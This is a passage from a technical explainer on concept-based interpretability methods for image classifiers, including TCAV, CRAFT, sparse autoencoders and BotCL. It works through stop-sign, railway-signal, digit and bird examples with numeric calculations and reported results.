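For example, suppose a layer has only two features, the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The derivative is positive, so moving this photograph's features towards "octagonal" raises the score for "stop".

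The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images with a positive derivative:

TCAV = #{x in the class : S(x) > 0} / #{x in the class}

If five photographs of stop signs have the derivatives 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.02 and −0.6, four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The photograph with 0.02 counts as much as the one with 0.5, because the TCAV score measures how often the concept raises the class score, not by how much.

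Even a meaningless set of images produces some direction v and hence some TCAV score. Kim and colleagues guard against this by fitting the probe many times, typically 500, against different sets of random images. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain, and halve the usual significance threshold to reduce false positives. The reference value is 0.5 because a direction with no consistent relation to the class should raise and lower the class score about equally often. In one network, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras at one layer but failed the test.

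With 500 runs, a very small effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard error of about 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 is significant. In the layer just before the class scores, even a very weak effect can produce a TCAV score of 1. The class score is usually a weighted sum of that layer's features, so the gradient is the same for every image, and each TCAV score is 0 or 1 unless the derivative is exactly zero.

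The test also can't show that a direction has the right label. If every image in the "octagonal" set is a real stop sign, the probe may respond to the lettering in all 500 runs. The result would then be stable and significant but have the wrong label. Changing the random images doesn't help, because the fault is in the concept images.

The best evidence that TCAV can measure how much a network uses a concept comes from an experiment with captions. Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures that had a word written on them. The word always matched the class in one training set and was less reliable in the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where accuracy would fall if a network had depended on the word rather than the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers. When 50 people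 used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption was more important to a network, they were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

However, a picture and its caption are easy to separate. Kim and colleagues could make images for the caption concept by keeping the word and shuffling all the other pixels. A sign's colour, outline and lettering belong to the same small object, so TCAV may not work as well for them as it did for captions.

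### How the probe images change the result

A probe depends on the images used to fit it as well as on the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts to one scene classifier, using images from two different datasets. The probes worked well on both, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "rock" it was slightly negative. The researchers suspect the cause is differences between the datasets, such as how common each concept is. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the images in one and 0.5 per cent in the other.

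Two probes can give the same scores even when their vectors are perpendicular. Suppose two features are equal on every photograph. A probe with v = (1, 0) uses only the first feature and a probe with v = (0, 1) uses only the second, so they score every photograph identically, although their cosine similarity is 0. If the class score increases with the first feature and does not depend on the second, its derivative is positive along the first vector and zero along the second. Two probes that detect a concept equally well can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the network uses it.

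*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines how a vector can represent something other than the concept it is named after. A vector for "striped" may also respond to red, in which case its TCAV score partly measures the effect of red. It may also represent stripes only on one side of the image. Vectors for the same concept in two layers can affect the class score differently, so testing only one layer can be misleading. The researchers study these problems with Elements, a set of generated images in which they control how colours, shapes and textures relate to the classes.

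They also found in a skin cancer example that the images chosen to lack the concept can change what the vector means. The same can happen with signs. If the comparison images for "octagonal" are landscape photographs, the probe only has to distinguish signs from landscapes. Kim and colleagues' relative vectors address this by comparing related concepts directly. Fitting "octagonal" against circles, triangles and diamonds makes v less likely to mean just "traffic sign".

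Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting vectors in several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities and plotting how a vector depends on position. These checks don't require retraining the classifier. They can reveal a poor vector, but passing them doesn't prove that a vector represents only the concept it is named after.

It is better to use probe images that match the training photographs in everything except the combinations of colour, shape and symbol. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing probe images that resemble the classifier's training data. Generated signs may differ from photographs in blur, lighting and symbol style, and a network may process them differently. But if the combinations match too, "octagonal" and "STOP" will always occur together, as they do in the photographs.

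Dankworth and colleagues partly address the difference in style by mixing some of the original task data into the probe images. This should help the probes work on photographs, but any real stop signs in the mixture reintroduce some of the correlation. A more informative check would fit the probe to generated signs alone and test it on photographs. A probe for "octagonal" whose training images included blue diamonds marked "STOP" would be unlikely to rely on the lettering, so success on real stop signs would suggest that it detects the outline there too.

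### Removing a concept from the features or the image

A positive derivative shows that a small step towards a concept raises the class score, but the network might make the same decision without the concept. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) remove concepts from the features and check whether the predicted class changes. If removing "octagonal" changes the prediction from "stop" to another class, the network needed that information to classify that photograph as "stop".

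If a classifier can recognise a stop sign from either its outline or its lettering, removing both will change the prediction but removing only one will not, so testing them one at a time makes each look irrelevant. Canizales and colleagues therefore search for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction, and for the smallest sets that are enough to preserve it. In one of their examples, the concept "harbour" was enough to preserve the prediction "ship", so the network could apparently recognise the ship from its surroundings.

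Removing one concept can disturb another. Suppose the vectors for "octagonal" and "STOP" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. If an image's features lie exactly along the "STOP" vector with a strength of 1, their strength along "octagonal" is 0.6. Removing the "octagonal" part leaves a strength of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 along "STOP", so the lettering loses more than a third of its strength. If the predicted class changes, the lost lettering may be the cause. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that removal can affect concepts that should stay.

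Changing the image avoids this problem, since a graphics program can replace the outline without changing the lettering. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest generating images with and without a concept as one way to test causes. The impossible signs would suit this purpose. If the classifier still labels a red circle marked "STOP" as "stop", it doesn't need the octagonal outline to recognise that sign. If it labels a red octagon marked "50" as "speed limit 50", the symbol outweighs the colour and shape.

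A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the classifier may fail just because the picture is unfamiliar. Generated images of ordinary stop signs can serve as a control. If the classifier recognises them as reliably as photographs but fails when only the outline changes, the drawing style is unlikely to be the reason. Even then, the test only shows how the classifier behaves on signs that do not exist on real roads. A classifier that needs the octagon in this test might still recognise a real stop sign whose edge is covered by snow.

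## Railway signals: concepts found inside a trained classifier

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has thought of and collected images for, so it will miss a classifier's reliance on some oddity of the photographs that nobody has noticed. Other methods search a trained network's features for recurring patterns, which people name afterwards. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) used one such method, CRAFT, on a classifier for French railway signals.

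The photographs come from FRSign, a public dataset with more than 100,000 hand-labelled images in 393 video sequences recorded from trains. The classifier receives only the part of each image that shows the signal, and assigns it to one of six classes, such as a red light or a yellow and a red light together. Neighbouring video frames look nearly the same, so Fel put each whole sequence in either the training set or the test set. A ResNet50 trained on the class labels classified 92 per cent of the test images correctly.

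Some of the classifier's apparent errors were labeling errors. In other cases the label was correct, but the light or the camera had distorted the signal's appearance. Fel asks what a classifier should answer when a violet signal looks red in the picture. A concept label "violet" derived from the class would describe the signal's actual color, not the color visible in the photograph.

### The white signal

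Fel first examined the classifier with saliency maps. For red, yellow and violet signals, the maps highlighted the lamps. For white signals, they highlighted other areas, which varied from picture to picture. He then generated an image for each class that maximized the classifier's score for that class. The image for white was hard to interpret, but it suggested that the outline of the light mattered.

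CRAFT added little for red and orange, where the most important patterns were again on the lamps. For white, the most important pattern was a sheared appearance at the borders of the image. Fel thinks this confirms his earlier guess about the outline, and suspects a bias in the dataset. But the border of an image is different from the outline of a light. If the border matters, the classifier may have learned something about how the images were recorded or cropped rather than about the signal. Replacing the borders of white-signal images with borders from other classes would test this.

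He also looked at patterns that contribute to a class score without being the most important one, which he calls support concepts. He hypothesizes that a saliency map can highlight the lamp and still miss weaker features that also raise the score, some of which may be shortcuts. The red signal could then have a problem similar to the white one, even though its saliency map looks fine. This is still a conjecture based on four examples.

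### Grouping pieces of images

An earlier method, ACE, finds patterns by cutting up images. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied it to 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 images of each. ACE divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that small segments can capture textures and large ones parts or whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the size the network expects and records the segment's features in a late layer. It then clusters segments with similar features and discards those far from the centre of their cluster. Finally, it gives each cluster a TCAV score for its effect on the class.

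As a person might expect, the tyres and the police lettering were important for "police van", and the asphalt was not. For "basketball", however, the players' jerseys were more important than the ball. A person choosing concepts to test might never have tried jerseys, but Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them.

ACE puts each segment in exactly one group, so a segment showing a bright, round, red signal lamp can't belong to separate groups for colour, shape and brightness. Fel makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that a representation with one concept per item can't express combinations of concepts.

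### Splitting features into patterns

CRAFT allows combinations. It collects the features of many image crops from one class in a table A, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

A ≈ U Vᵀ

Each column of V is a pattern in the features, and each row of U lists how much of each pattern a crop contains. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which requires all the numbers in U and V to be zero or above, so a crop is a sum of patterns that cannot cancel one another.

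Fel shows that several other methods solve the same problem under different restrictions:

| Method | Restriction on the patterns or their amounts |
|---|---|
| Clustering, as in ACE | Each item contains exactly one pattern |
| Principal component analysis | Patterns are perpendicular, and amounts can be negative |
| Non-negative factorisation, as in CRAFT | Patterns and amounts are never negative |
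| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes the amounts, and only a few are above zero |

A small example with invented numbers shows what the factorisation can and can't separate. Suppose a layer has only three features, which happen to respond to redness, brightness and edges, and that we have three crops from images of red signals:

| Crop | Redness | Brightness | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
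| Lamp | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Lamp and edge of the signal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Edge of the signal | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Two patterns, P = (1, 2, 0) and Q = (0, 0, 1), reproduce this table exactly. The lamp is 2P, the edge is 2Q, and the crop with both is P + 3Q = (1, 2, 3). P combines redness and brightness because they always occur together in the same proportion here. Someone who looked at the crops with the most P would see lit red lamps and might call the pattern "red".

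If a third pattern is allowed, separate patterns for redness, brightness and edges also reproduce the table exactly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer them to P and Q. Crops of white signals, such as (0, 3, 0), would supply brightness without redness. But P, Q and a pattern for brightness alone could still reproduce every crop, with P standing for "red and lit". An unlit red board, at (1, 0, 0), would rule this out, because P would add brightness that the board doesn't have and no other pattern could subtract it.

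CRAFT normally extracts patterns from one class at a time, so an analysis of red signals doesn't include the white ones. "Octagonal" and "STOP" raised the same problem, but here no one has written down the two concepts in advance.

To rank the patterns, CRAFT multiplies their amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how much the class score varies. If h is the score, the total Sobol index of pattern i is

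Sᵢ = E[Var(h | all other amounts)] / Var(h)

The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, when only the amount of pattern i changes. Suppose the score for "red" rises by 4 for each unit of P and by 1 for each unit of Q. The score for the crop P + 3Q is then 4m₁ + 3m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers. Their contributions to the variance are in the ratio 16 to 9, so P has an index of 0.64 and Q has an index of 0.36. The edge, Q, is a support concept here. It accounts for more than a third of the variation, though P accounts for more. The index has no sign, so a pattern that lowered the score by the same amount would get the same value.

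CRAFT can also split a pattern into narrower ones by factorising it again, and can draw a saliency map for each pattern to show where it occurs.

### Sparse autoencoders

A factorisation into a few patterns suits one class, but a network trained on many classes may use thousands. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of features as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained one on CLIP's image features, expanding 1,024 features into 8,192 dictionary entries. For features a, the autoencoder computes the amounts u and a reconstruction â:

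u = ReLU(W_Eᵀ a)

â = W_Dᵀ u

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_E and W_D are tables of weights, and W_D contains the dictionary, with one list of numbers for each entry. Training minimises

‖â − a‖² + λ Σⱼ uⱼ

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate. The second penalises the sum of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. Neither term uses class labels, and Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on web images unrelated to the classes they later wanted to predict.

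The penalty can favour entries that merge concepts. If every dictionary entry has length 1, a common convention, the features (1, 2, 0) from the railway example can be reconstructed perfectly in two ways. Separate entries for redness and brightness need amounts of 1 and 2, a total of 3. A single entry in the direction of (1, 2, 0) needs an amount of √5, or about 2.24. The penalty is lower for the single entry, so training favours this entry for "red and lit". A dictionary with enough room may keep it even if the images also include white lamps and unlit red boards.

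### From a pattern to a name

In the railway study, Fel named the patterns after looking at the crops that contained the most of each. Ghorbani and colleagues tested how much people agree on such names. They showed 30 participants groups of segments and asked them to describe each group in one word. On average, 56 per cent gave the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions were reasonable, but only "human" or "person" would also fit a picture of someone's back.

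Rao and colleagues automated this step. Each dictionary entry p is a direction in the space that CLIP uses for both images and words, so they compared p with CLIP's representation T(v) of each of the 20,000 most frequent English words, and chose the closest:

name = argmaxᵥ cos(p, T(v))

The name an entry receives depends on the available vocabulary, even when the entry itself stays the same. Two entries were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those phrases to the vocabulary, each entry got the more precise name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon".

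In a survey with 22 responses, people judged the autoencoder's entries more consistent and more accurately named than CLIP's original features. They gave lower ratings to entries whose closest word was still a poor match. Some names were misleading even when the pattern was clear. For example, an entry called "bros" responded to pictures with two of something, whether people, dogs, rats or cats.

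A concept with a good name can also respond to things that often appear alongside what it names. The classifier mistook the inside of a bus station for an airport terminal, and "plane" was among the concepts that contributed most, although there was no plane in the picture. For a picture of a lagoon without a canoe, the top concept was "canoeing". Rao and colleagues suggest that CLIP or their own model had learned which things tend to occur together. The images that activate "plane" most strongly may all contain planes, so looking at them wouldn't reveal the problem.

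Sometimes a concept's name is nearly or exactly the class name. The top concepts for the class "cliff" included "cliffs", and those for "harbor" included "harbor". Rao and colleagues explain that they used a general vocabulary, assumed no knowledge of the classes and took features from CLIP's last layer. The label-free methods for birds and other images filter out phrases that resemble a class name, which works when the phrase defines what the concept layer learns. Here the method learns the pattern before naming it, so deleting "cliffs" from the vocabulary would only give the same pattern its next-best word, much as deleting "bridge" produced "prague". The explanation would look less circular, but the calculation would be the same.

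A name is therefore a hypothesis about every picture that activates the pattern, including pictures nobody has checked. If the pattern means "red", it should be active for an unlit red board and inactive for a white lamp.

### Building a classifier from discovered concepts

A concept bottleneck model can use discovered patterns instead of a predefined list of concepts. Rao and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed and, for each dataset, trained a linear classifier on the amount of each pattern it found in an image. Only the classifier's training used the class labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent, all using the same version of CLIP.

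| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no concepts | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 |
| Discovered concepts | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |

They also tested whether the concept names were accurate enough to guide changes to a classifier. In the Waterbirds-100 dataset, every training image shows a land bird on land or a water bird on water, while the test set also contains the opposite combinations. They trained a classifier with only five concepts for each of the two classes, then sorted the ten concepts by name. Five names described birds ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks"), and the other five, including "forest" and "beach", did not. Switching off the five non-bird concepts raised overall accuracy from 82.8 to 89.4 per cent, and accuracy for water birds on land from 57.5 to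 71.3 per cent. Switching off the bird concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8 per cent.

This is better evidence than a gallery of matching images, because the names predicted results on new combinations. But it supports only a coarse distinction between bird and background. "Gull" and "sparrow" are kinds of bird, so they are much closer to class labels than to visual properties such as "hooked beak". One of the ten names, "clic", has no obvious meaning.

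A dictionary of 8,192 entries is also too large to check by hand. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025) reduces the number of entries used for each image with a gate that depends on the image. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, instead build a smaller list for each task. They first train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on a backbone's features and the class labels. A second classifier, the student, learns from a few entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Each round of training adds the entry that best explains where the student still differs from the teacher.

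To find that entry, they fit the selected concepts to the teacher's outputs by least squares, which leaves a table of errors R. They take the images with the largest errors and locate the areas that influence the teacher but not the student. Dictionary entries active in those areas become candidates. If cⱼ lists the activity of candidate j on all the images, its score is

sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀ R‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

Suppose there is one output and three images, with errors of 2, 0 and −1. A candidate active only on the first image, (1, 0, 0), scores 2. A candidate equally active on all three, (1, 1, 1), scores (2 + 0 − 1)/√3 ≈ 0.58. The method picks the first because its activity better matches the errors. On one dataset, it added a concept for toothed chains in round 11, which improved recognition of chainsaws.

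After selection, the student trains with a randomly chosen number of concepts, always starting from the beginning of the list. It can then stop adding concepts once its confidence is high enough. It used two concepts to reach 90 per cent confidence on a picture of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95 per cent on a picture of a polar bear.

Stammer and colleagues tested six image datasets with between 7 and 102 classes: everyday objects, dog breeds, machines, a mixture of animals and machines, flowers, and skin lesions. The student used 145 concepts on average, and its accuracy was 0.4 points below the teacher's. On three of the datasets, the student reached 90 per cent of its full accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer. It needed 135 for the skin lesions, perhaps because the teacher performed poorly on them. On all but one dataset, the student used fewer concepts than four earlier bottlenecks, including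 the selective one from 2025 and Discover-then-Name.

However, a control with random selection used 231 concepts and was only 2.1 points below the teacher. Careful selection evidently shortens the list, and with it the images that activate each concept were also more alike. But as with the bottlenecks built on random words, high accuracy is weak evidence that the individual concepts are the right ones.

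### Completeness, deletion and insertion

Completeness measures how much of a network's accuracy the concepts preserve. One way to calculate it is

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

For Discover-then-Name on ImageNet, where guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time, this gives (72.9 − 0.1)/(73.3 − 0.1), or 99.5 per cent. Such a value is not very impressive, because if the amounts u are enough to reconstruct the features accurately, a linear classifier on u can copy almost any linear classifier on the features. The same reasoning applies to the accuracy of linear bottlenecks built on random words.

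Insertion and deletion tests measure how quickly the output changes as concepts are added or removed in order of importance. Ghorbani and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using image segments. Adding the five most important concepts restored about 80 per cent of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. They also scattered pieces of the four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80 per cent of these collages.

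Fel instead removes patterns from the features by leaving them out of the product U Vᵀ. In a test on more than 100,000 images, removing the patterns ranked highest by Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing those ranked highest by TCAV scores. This supports the Sobol ranking but not the names given to the patterns. In the railway example, removing P takes away both redness and brightness, so a fall in the score for "red" can't show which of them the classifier depends on.

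A shortcut can pass these tests too. If the classifier recognises white signals by the borders of the images, a pattern for the borders will be important and help to preserve accuracy. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts their own method selects will reproduce any shortcut the teacher relies on, but they argue that a short list of concepts makes the shortcut easier for a person to spot.

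### Stability and human judgement

Another check is to extract the patterns again, from different images or a different random starting point, and compare the two sets. Fel uses stability as one of the measures for comparing extraction methods. A pattern that appears in only one run is a poor basis for an explanation. But a stable pattern can still have the wrong name. Any new sample of red signals would contain lit red lamps, so a pattern that combines redness with brightness could appear in every run.

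To test whether a pattern is coherent, researchers ask people to pick out an intruder from among several examples of the pattern. Ghorbani and colleagues' 30 participants found the intruder among six images 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled. To test CRAFT, Fel used five crops and took the intruder from a different pattern in the same class, so participants couldn't succeed just by noticing a different kind of object. Machine-learning experts were right 70 per cent of the time and other people 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. After CRAFT had split the patterns further, the figures rose to 75 and 67 per cent, although the gain for experts could have been due to chance.

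People's success at this task shows that the examples have something in common, but does not identify it. If four crops show lit red lamps and the fifth shows a metal post, participants will find the post whether they are thinking of colour or light. Even if they all write "red" underneath, the concept could still be either colour or light.

Fel also measured whether explanations help people understand what a classifier does. CRAFT helped more than ACE and all the saliency methods he tested with two classifiers, a biased one that told huskies from wolves and one that identified leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. When the task was to understand why a network confused red foxes with kit foxes, no method helped more than the baseline. An explanation can help people understand a classifier even if the name it gives a concept is inexact. For example, someone who learns that the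 classifier answers "red" whenever a lit red lamp is visible will predict its answers well on ordinary railway photographs.

Telling the two meanings apart requires pictures in which they differ. An editor could turn a lit red lamp white in one copy without making it darker, and dim it in another without changing its hue. A pattern for "red" should disappear in the white copy and remain in the dim one, a pattern for "lit lamp" should do the opposite, and a pattern for the combination should weaken in both. Stammer and colleagues propose much the same procedure for naming their concepts, in which an automated agent generates and edits images to find where a concept stops responding. They recommend that a person still check the names, and list verifying them as future work.

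## Digits and birds: concepts learned together with the classes

CRAFT and sparse autoencoders extract patterns from a network after training. A network can also form concepts during training, while it learns the classes. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes BotCL, a classifier that does this. The researchers choose the number of concepts, k, but not what the concepts are. The method needs no annotation other than class labels.

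### From an image to a class

A backbone first turns the image into a grid of features, with one list of numbers for each position. BotCL also learns a list of numbers c_κ for each concept κ, the concept's prototype. It compares each prototype with the features at every position, which gives an attention map:

a_κ = φ(Q(c_κ)ᵀ K(F′))

F′ stands for the features with information about position added, Q and K are small neural networks, and φ converts the results to values between 0 and 1. High values mark the places where the concept appears. The concept score adds up the attention over all positions m:

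t_κ = tanh(Σₘ a_κm)

The tanh function keeps the score below 1. A total attention of 0 gives a score of 0, a total of 0.5 gives 0.46, and a total of 3 gives 0.995. Each class score is a weighted sum of the k concept scores, computed as W t, where W is a table of learned weights. BotCL is therefore a concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels.

The choice of φ depends on the images. For handwritten digits, the concepts compete for each position, so two seldom occupy the same place. For photographs they don't compete, because a colour, a texture and a shape can be in the same place.

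### The training losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

L = l_cls + λ_R l_R + λ_con l_con + λ_dis l_dis + λ_qua l_qua

- Classification, l_cls, penalises wrong classes.
- l_R has two versions. For digits it is a reconstruction loss, ‖D(t) − x‖², where a decoder D tries to redraw the image x from the k concept scores alone. For photographs, whose layout varies too much for this, it is a contrastive loss, which makes concept scores similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes.
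- Consistency, l_con, makes the features under a concept's attention similar in all the images where the concept is active.
- Distinctiveness, l_dis, makes the average features of different concepts dissimilar.
- Quantisation, l_qua, pushes every score towards 0 or 1.

The contrastive loss rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, t̂ = 2t − 1, and applies the sigmoid function σ to the dot product t̂ · t̂′ of two images' rescaled scores. Suppose two images have the same rescaled scores for three concepts, (1, 1, −1). The dot product is 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95. The loss is then −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, if the images belong to the same class, and −ln(1 − 0.95), or about 3, if they belong to different classes.

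This loss is lowest when every image of a class has the same concepts, so it encourages the network to learn its own class-concept table. Even if a branch hides a cardinal's crest, the loss pushes the crest score towards its value on other cardinals.

The loss also pushes different classes towards opposite lists. With only two classes, each concept could belong to one class and be little more than a class detector. With more classes, some sharing is unavoidable. If each of N classes has one fixed list of k concepts, the average product between classes can't fall below −k/(N − 1). For 200 classes and 50 concepts, this is about −0.25, and at that minimum two classes agree on about 25 of the 50 concepts on average.

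The distinctiveness term can discourage separating colour from shape. It compares features v_κ = F a_κ, which depend only on where a concept attends. If one concept responds to red, another to octagons, and both attend to the same plates in the same images, their features are identical and the penalty is at its maximum, although the concepts mean different things. A single concept for "red and octagonal" would avoid the penalty.

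### A handwritten 7

In the *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang and colleagues show how their model scores an image of a 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They allowed the model 20 concepts and used the reconstruction loss. Five concepts (3, 8, 11, 12 and 15) are active on this image. To get the score for "7", the model multiplies each concept's score by its weight for that digit and adds the results. Concepts 3 and 8 are among the largest contributors.

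Participants in a user study mostly described concept 8 as the end of a slanted line in the lower part of the image. When the researchers set concept 3's score to zero, the decoder drew a 9 instead of a 7, and the same happened with other 7s. The main paper describes what appears to be the same concept as the absence of the stroke that would close the circle. This is a sensible way to tell a 7 from a 9, but a person listing the features of a 7 might not think of it.

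The redrawn 9 shows how the decoder uses the score, but it doesn't show that the classifier would also change its answer. Concept 11 is harder to name because it highlights two separate regions, which a person might describe as a horizontal line at the top and a curve lower down.

Only eight of the 20 concepts were ever active on any digit, which is still enough to tell ten digits apart.

### Accuracy and the number of concepts

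BotCL used 50 concepts for the 200 species in CUB and 50 for the first 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracies as percentages. The synthetic images contain simple shapes, and several classes can apply to the same image.

| Model | MNIST | CUB | ImageNet, 200 classes | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8 | 73.1 | 78.6 | 99.9 |
| Self-explaining network | 98.5 | 64.2 | 67.3 | 98.4 |
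| ProtoPNet | 98.1 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 99.2 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 98.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 98.0 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 99.8 |

The contrastive version is slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on birds and ImageNet. This doesn't show that concepts help classification, because the ordinary network was trained without the contrastive loss. A fairer comparison would train both networks with that loss.

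Some of BotCL's accuracy also comes from a form of leakage, in which the concept scores carry information that a yes-or-no concept wouldn't contain. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues increased the weight of the quantisation term, and they explain that the scores encode details such as how much of the image a concept covers.

The number of concepts needs tuning for each dataset. In tests, accuracy was highest with 100 concepts for ten digits, 150 for 50 bird species and 100 for 50 ImageNet classes, and training failed with 300 or more concepts. When there are fewer concepts, each tends to be coarser. With 50 concepts, accuracy on ImageNet dropped below the ordinary network's once there were more than 200 classes. Stammer and colleagues avoid choosing the number in advance by adding concepts one at a time, but they select from patterns that already exist. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck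 Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (2026) describes a newer model with a similar attention mechanism, but someone still has to set the maximum number of object slots by hand.

The attention maps for the bird photographs look plausible. The classification of a yellow-headed blackbird depended mainly on concepts that seemed to represent the breast and the head. When the researchers switched off a concept for the yellow head and searched for images with similar concept scores, the results included more black-headed birds. Switching off a concept for the feet, which most species share, did not change the results.

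### Matching learned concepts to known shapes

An unnamed concept has no predefined right answer, so Wang and colleagues also used synthetic images whose contents they knew. Only five of the 15 shapes determine the 15 classes. One class, for example, applies whenever shape 2 or shape 5 is present. The shapes' colours are random and irrelevant to the classes.

A concept covers a shape in an image if its attention area includes more than 90 per cent of the shape. Coverage(s, κ) is the share of images containing shape s in which concept κ covers it. The researchers then assign a concept to each of the five relevant shapes so that the total coverage is as high as possible. Completeness is the average coverage of these matched pairs. Purity is the average, over the same pairs, of

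coverage(s, κ) / Σₛ′ coverage(s′, κ)

where the sum runs over the five relevant shapes. If a concept covers its own shape 90 per cent of the time, another shape 60 per cent of the time and no others, its purity is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. A concept that covers all five equally often has a purity of 0.2. A third measure, distinctiveness, is the average difference in coverage between the matched concepts.

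| Method | Concepts | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness | Class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL | 5 | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.281 | 83.5 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 5 | 0.630 | 0.724 | 0.215 | 65.2 |
| BotCL | 15 | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 99.8 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 15 | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.272 | 74.7 |
| ACE | 15 | 0.614 | 0.221 | 0.151 | – |

BotCL classifies far better than clustering, but its concepts are less pure. The class labels may contribute to this. A single concept for "shape 2 or shape 5" predicts one of the classes, so identifying that class doesn't require separating the two shapes. Wang and colleagues also note that different sets of concepts can give similar accuracy, because the same class labels may allow several interpretations of the concepts.

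Because the results improve between five and 15 concepts, they conclude that a larger number is better for interpretability. Part of the improvement may come from the matching, which can choose the best five from a larger pool. The ten concepts left over don't count towards purity or completeness, even if the classifier relies on them. The ten irrelevant shapes don't count against purity either.

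"Purity" has other meanings in this field. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines it as the similarity between the average of a class's concept phrases and the class name, so phrases that merely repeat the class name would score well.

### When one concept mixes colour and shape

Purity can only detect mixtures of things on the list of true concepts. The synthetic list contains shapes but no colours, so a concept that responded only to red triangles could have a purity of 1. But its completeness would be low, because it would miss triangles of the other six colours. BotCL's completeness of 0.925 with 15 concepts is therefore good evidence that its matched concepts don't depend on a particular colour.

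The random colours provide that evidence. If all octagons, and only octagons, were red, a concept for "red", "octagonal" or both would cover every octagon and have perfect completeness and purity. Adding "red" to the list wouldn't help, because both properties occupy the same plate. A concept that responded only to the outline would cover "red" and "octagonal" equally often and get a purity of 0.5.

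Other studies match learned concepts to concept labels instead of image regions, usually by F1. This can hide mixtures too. Suppose 100 images show 40 red octagons, 10 red circles, 10 blue octagons and 40 blue circles. A network learns two concepts: A is active only for red octagons, and B is active for anything red or octagonal. The F1 scores are:

| Learned concept | F1 for "red" | F1 for "octagonal" |
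|---|---|---|
| A: red and octagonal | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| B: red or octagonal | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The matching assigns one of them to "red" and the other to "octagonal", and the average is 0.90 either way. A reader would probably conclude that the network had learned both concepts fairly well, although it had learned neither. The tie in each row shows the problem, but a report of only the matched average omits the ties. Testing on equal numbers of the four combinations would lower the average to 0.73, while separate detectors for colour and shape would still score 1.

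### What people saw in the concepts

Wang and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe the digit and bird concepts. Participants saw the images that activated a concept most strongly, with the attended regions highlighted, and chose descriptions from a fixed vocabulary or answered "None of them". Twenty people judged each of the eight active MNIST concepts, and 30 judged each of 20 bird concepts. For comparison, the study included both concepts the researchers had marked by hand and random highlights on random images.

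| Dataset and concepts | Found a description (%) | Agreement between people | Overlap between concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, hand-marked | 100.0 | 0.838 | 0.071 |
| MNIST, BotCL | 82.5 | 0.581 | 0.199 |
| MNIST, random | 12.2 | 0.163 | 0.438 |
| CUB, hand-marked | 94.9 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| CUB, BotCL | 87.4 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| CUB, random | 21.2 | 0.198 | 0.574 |

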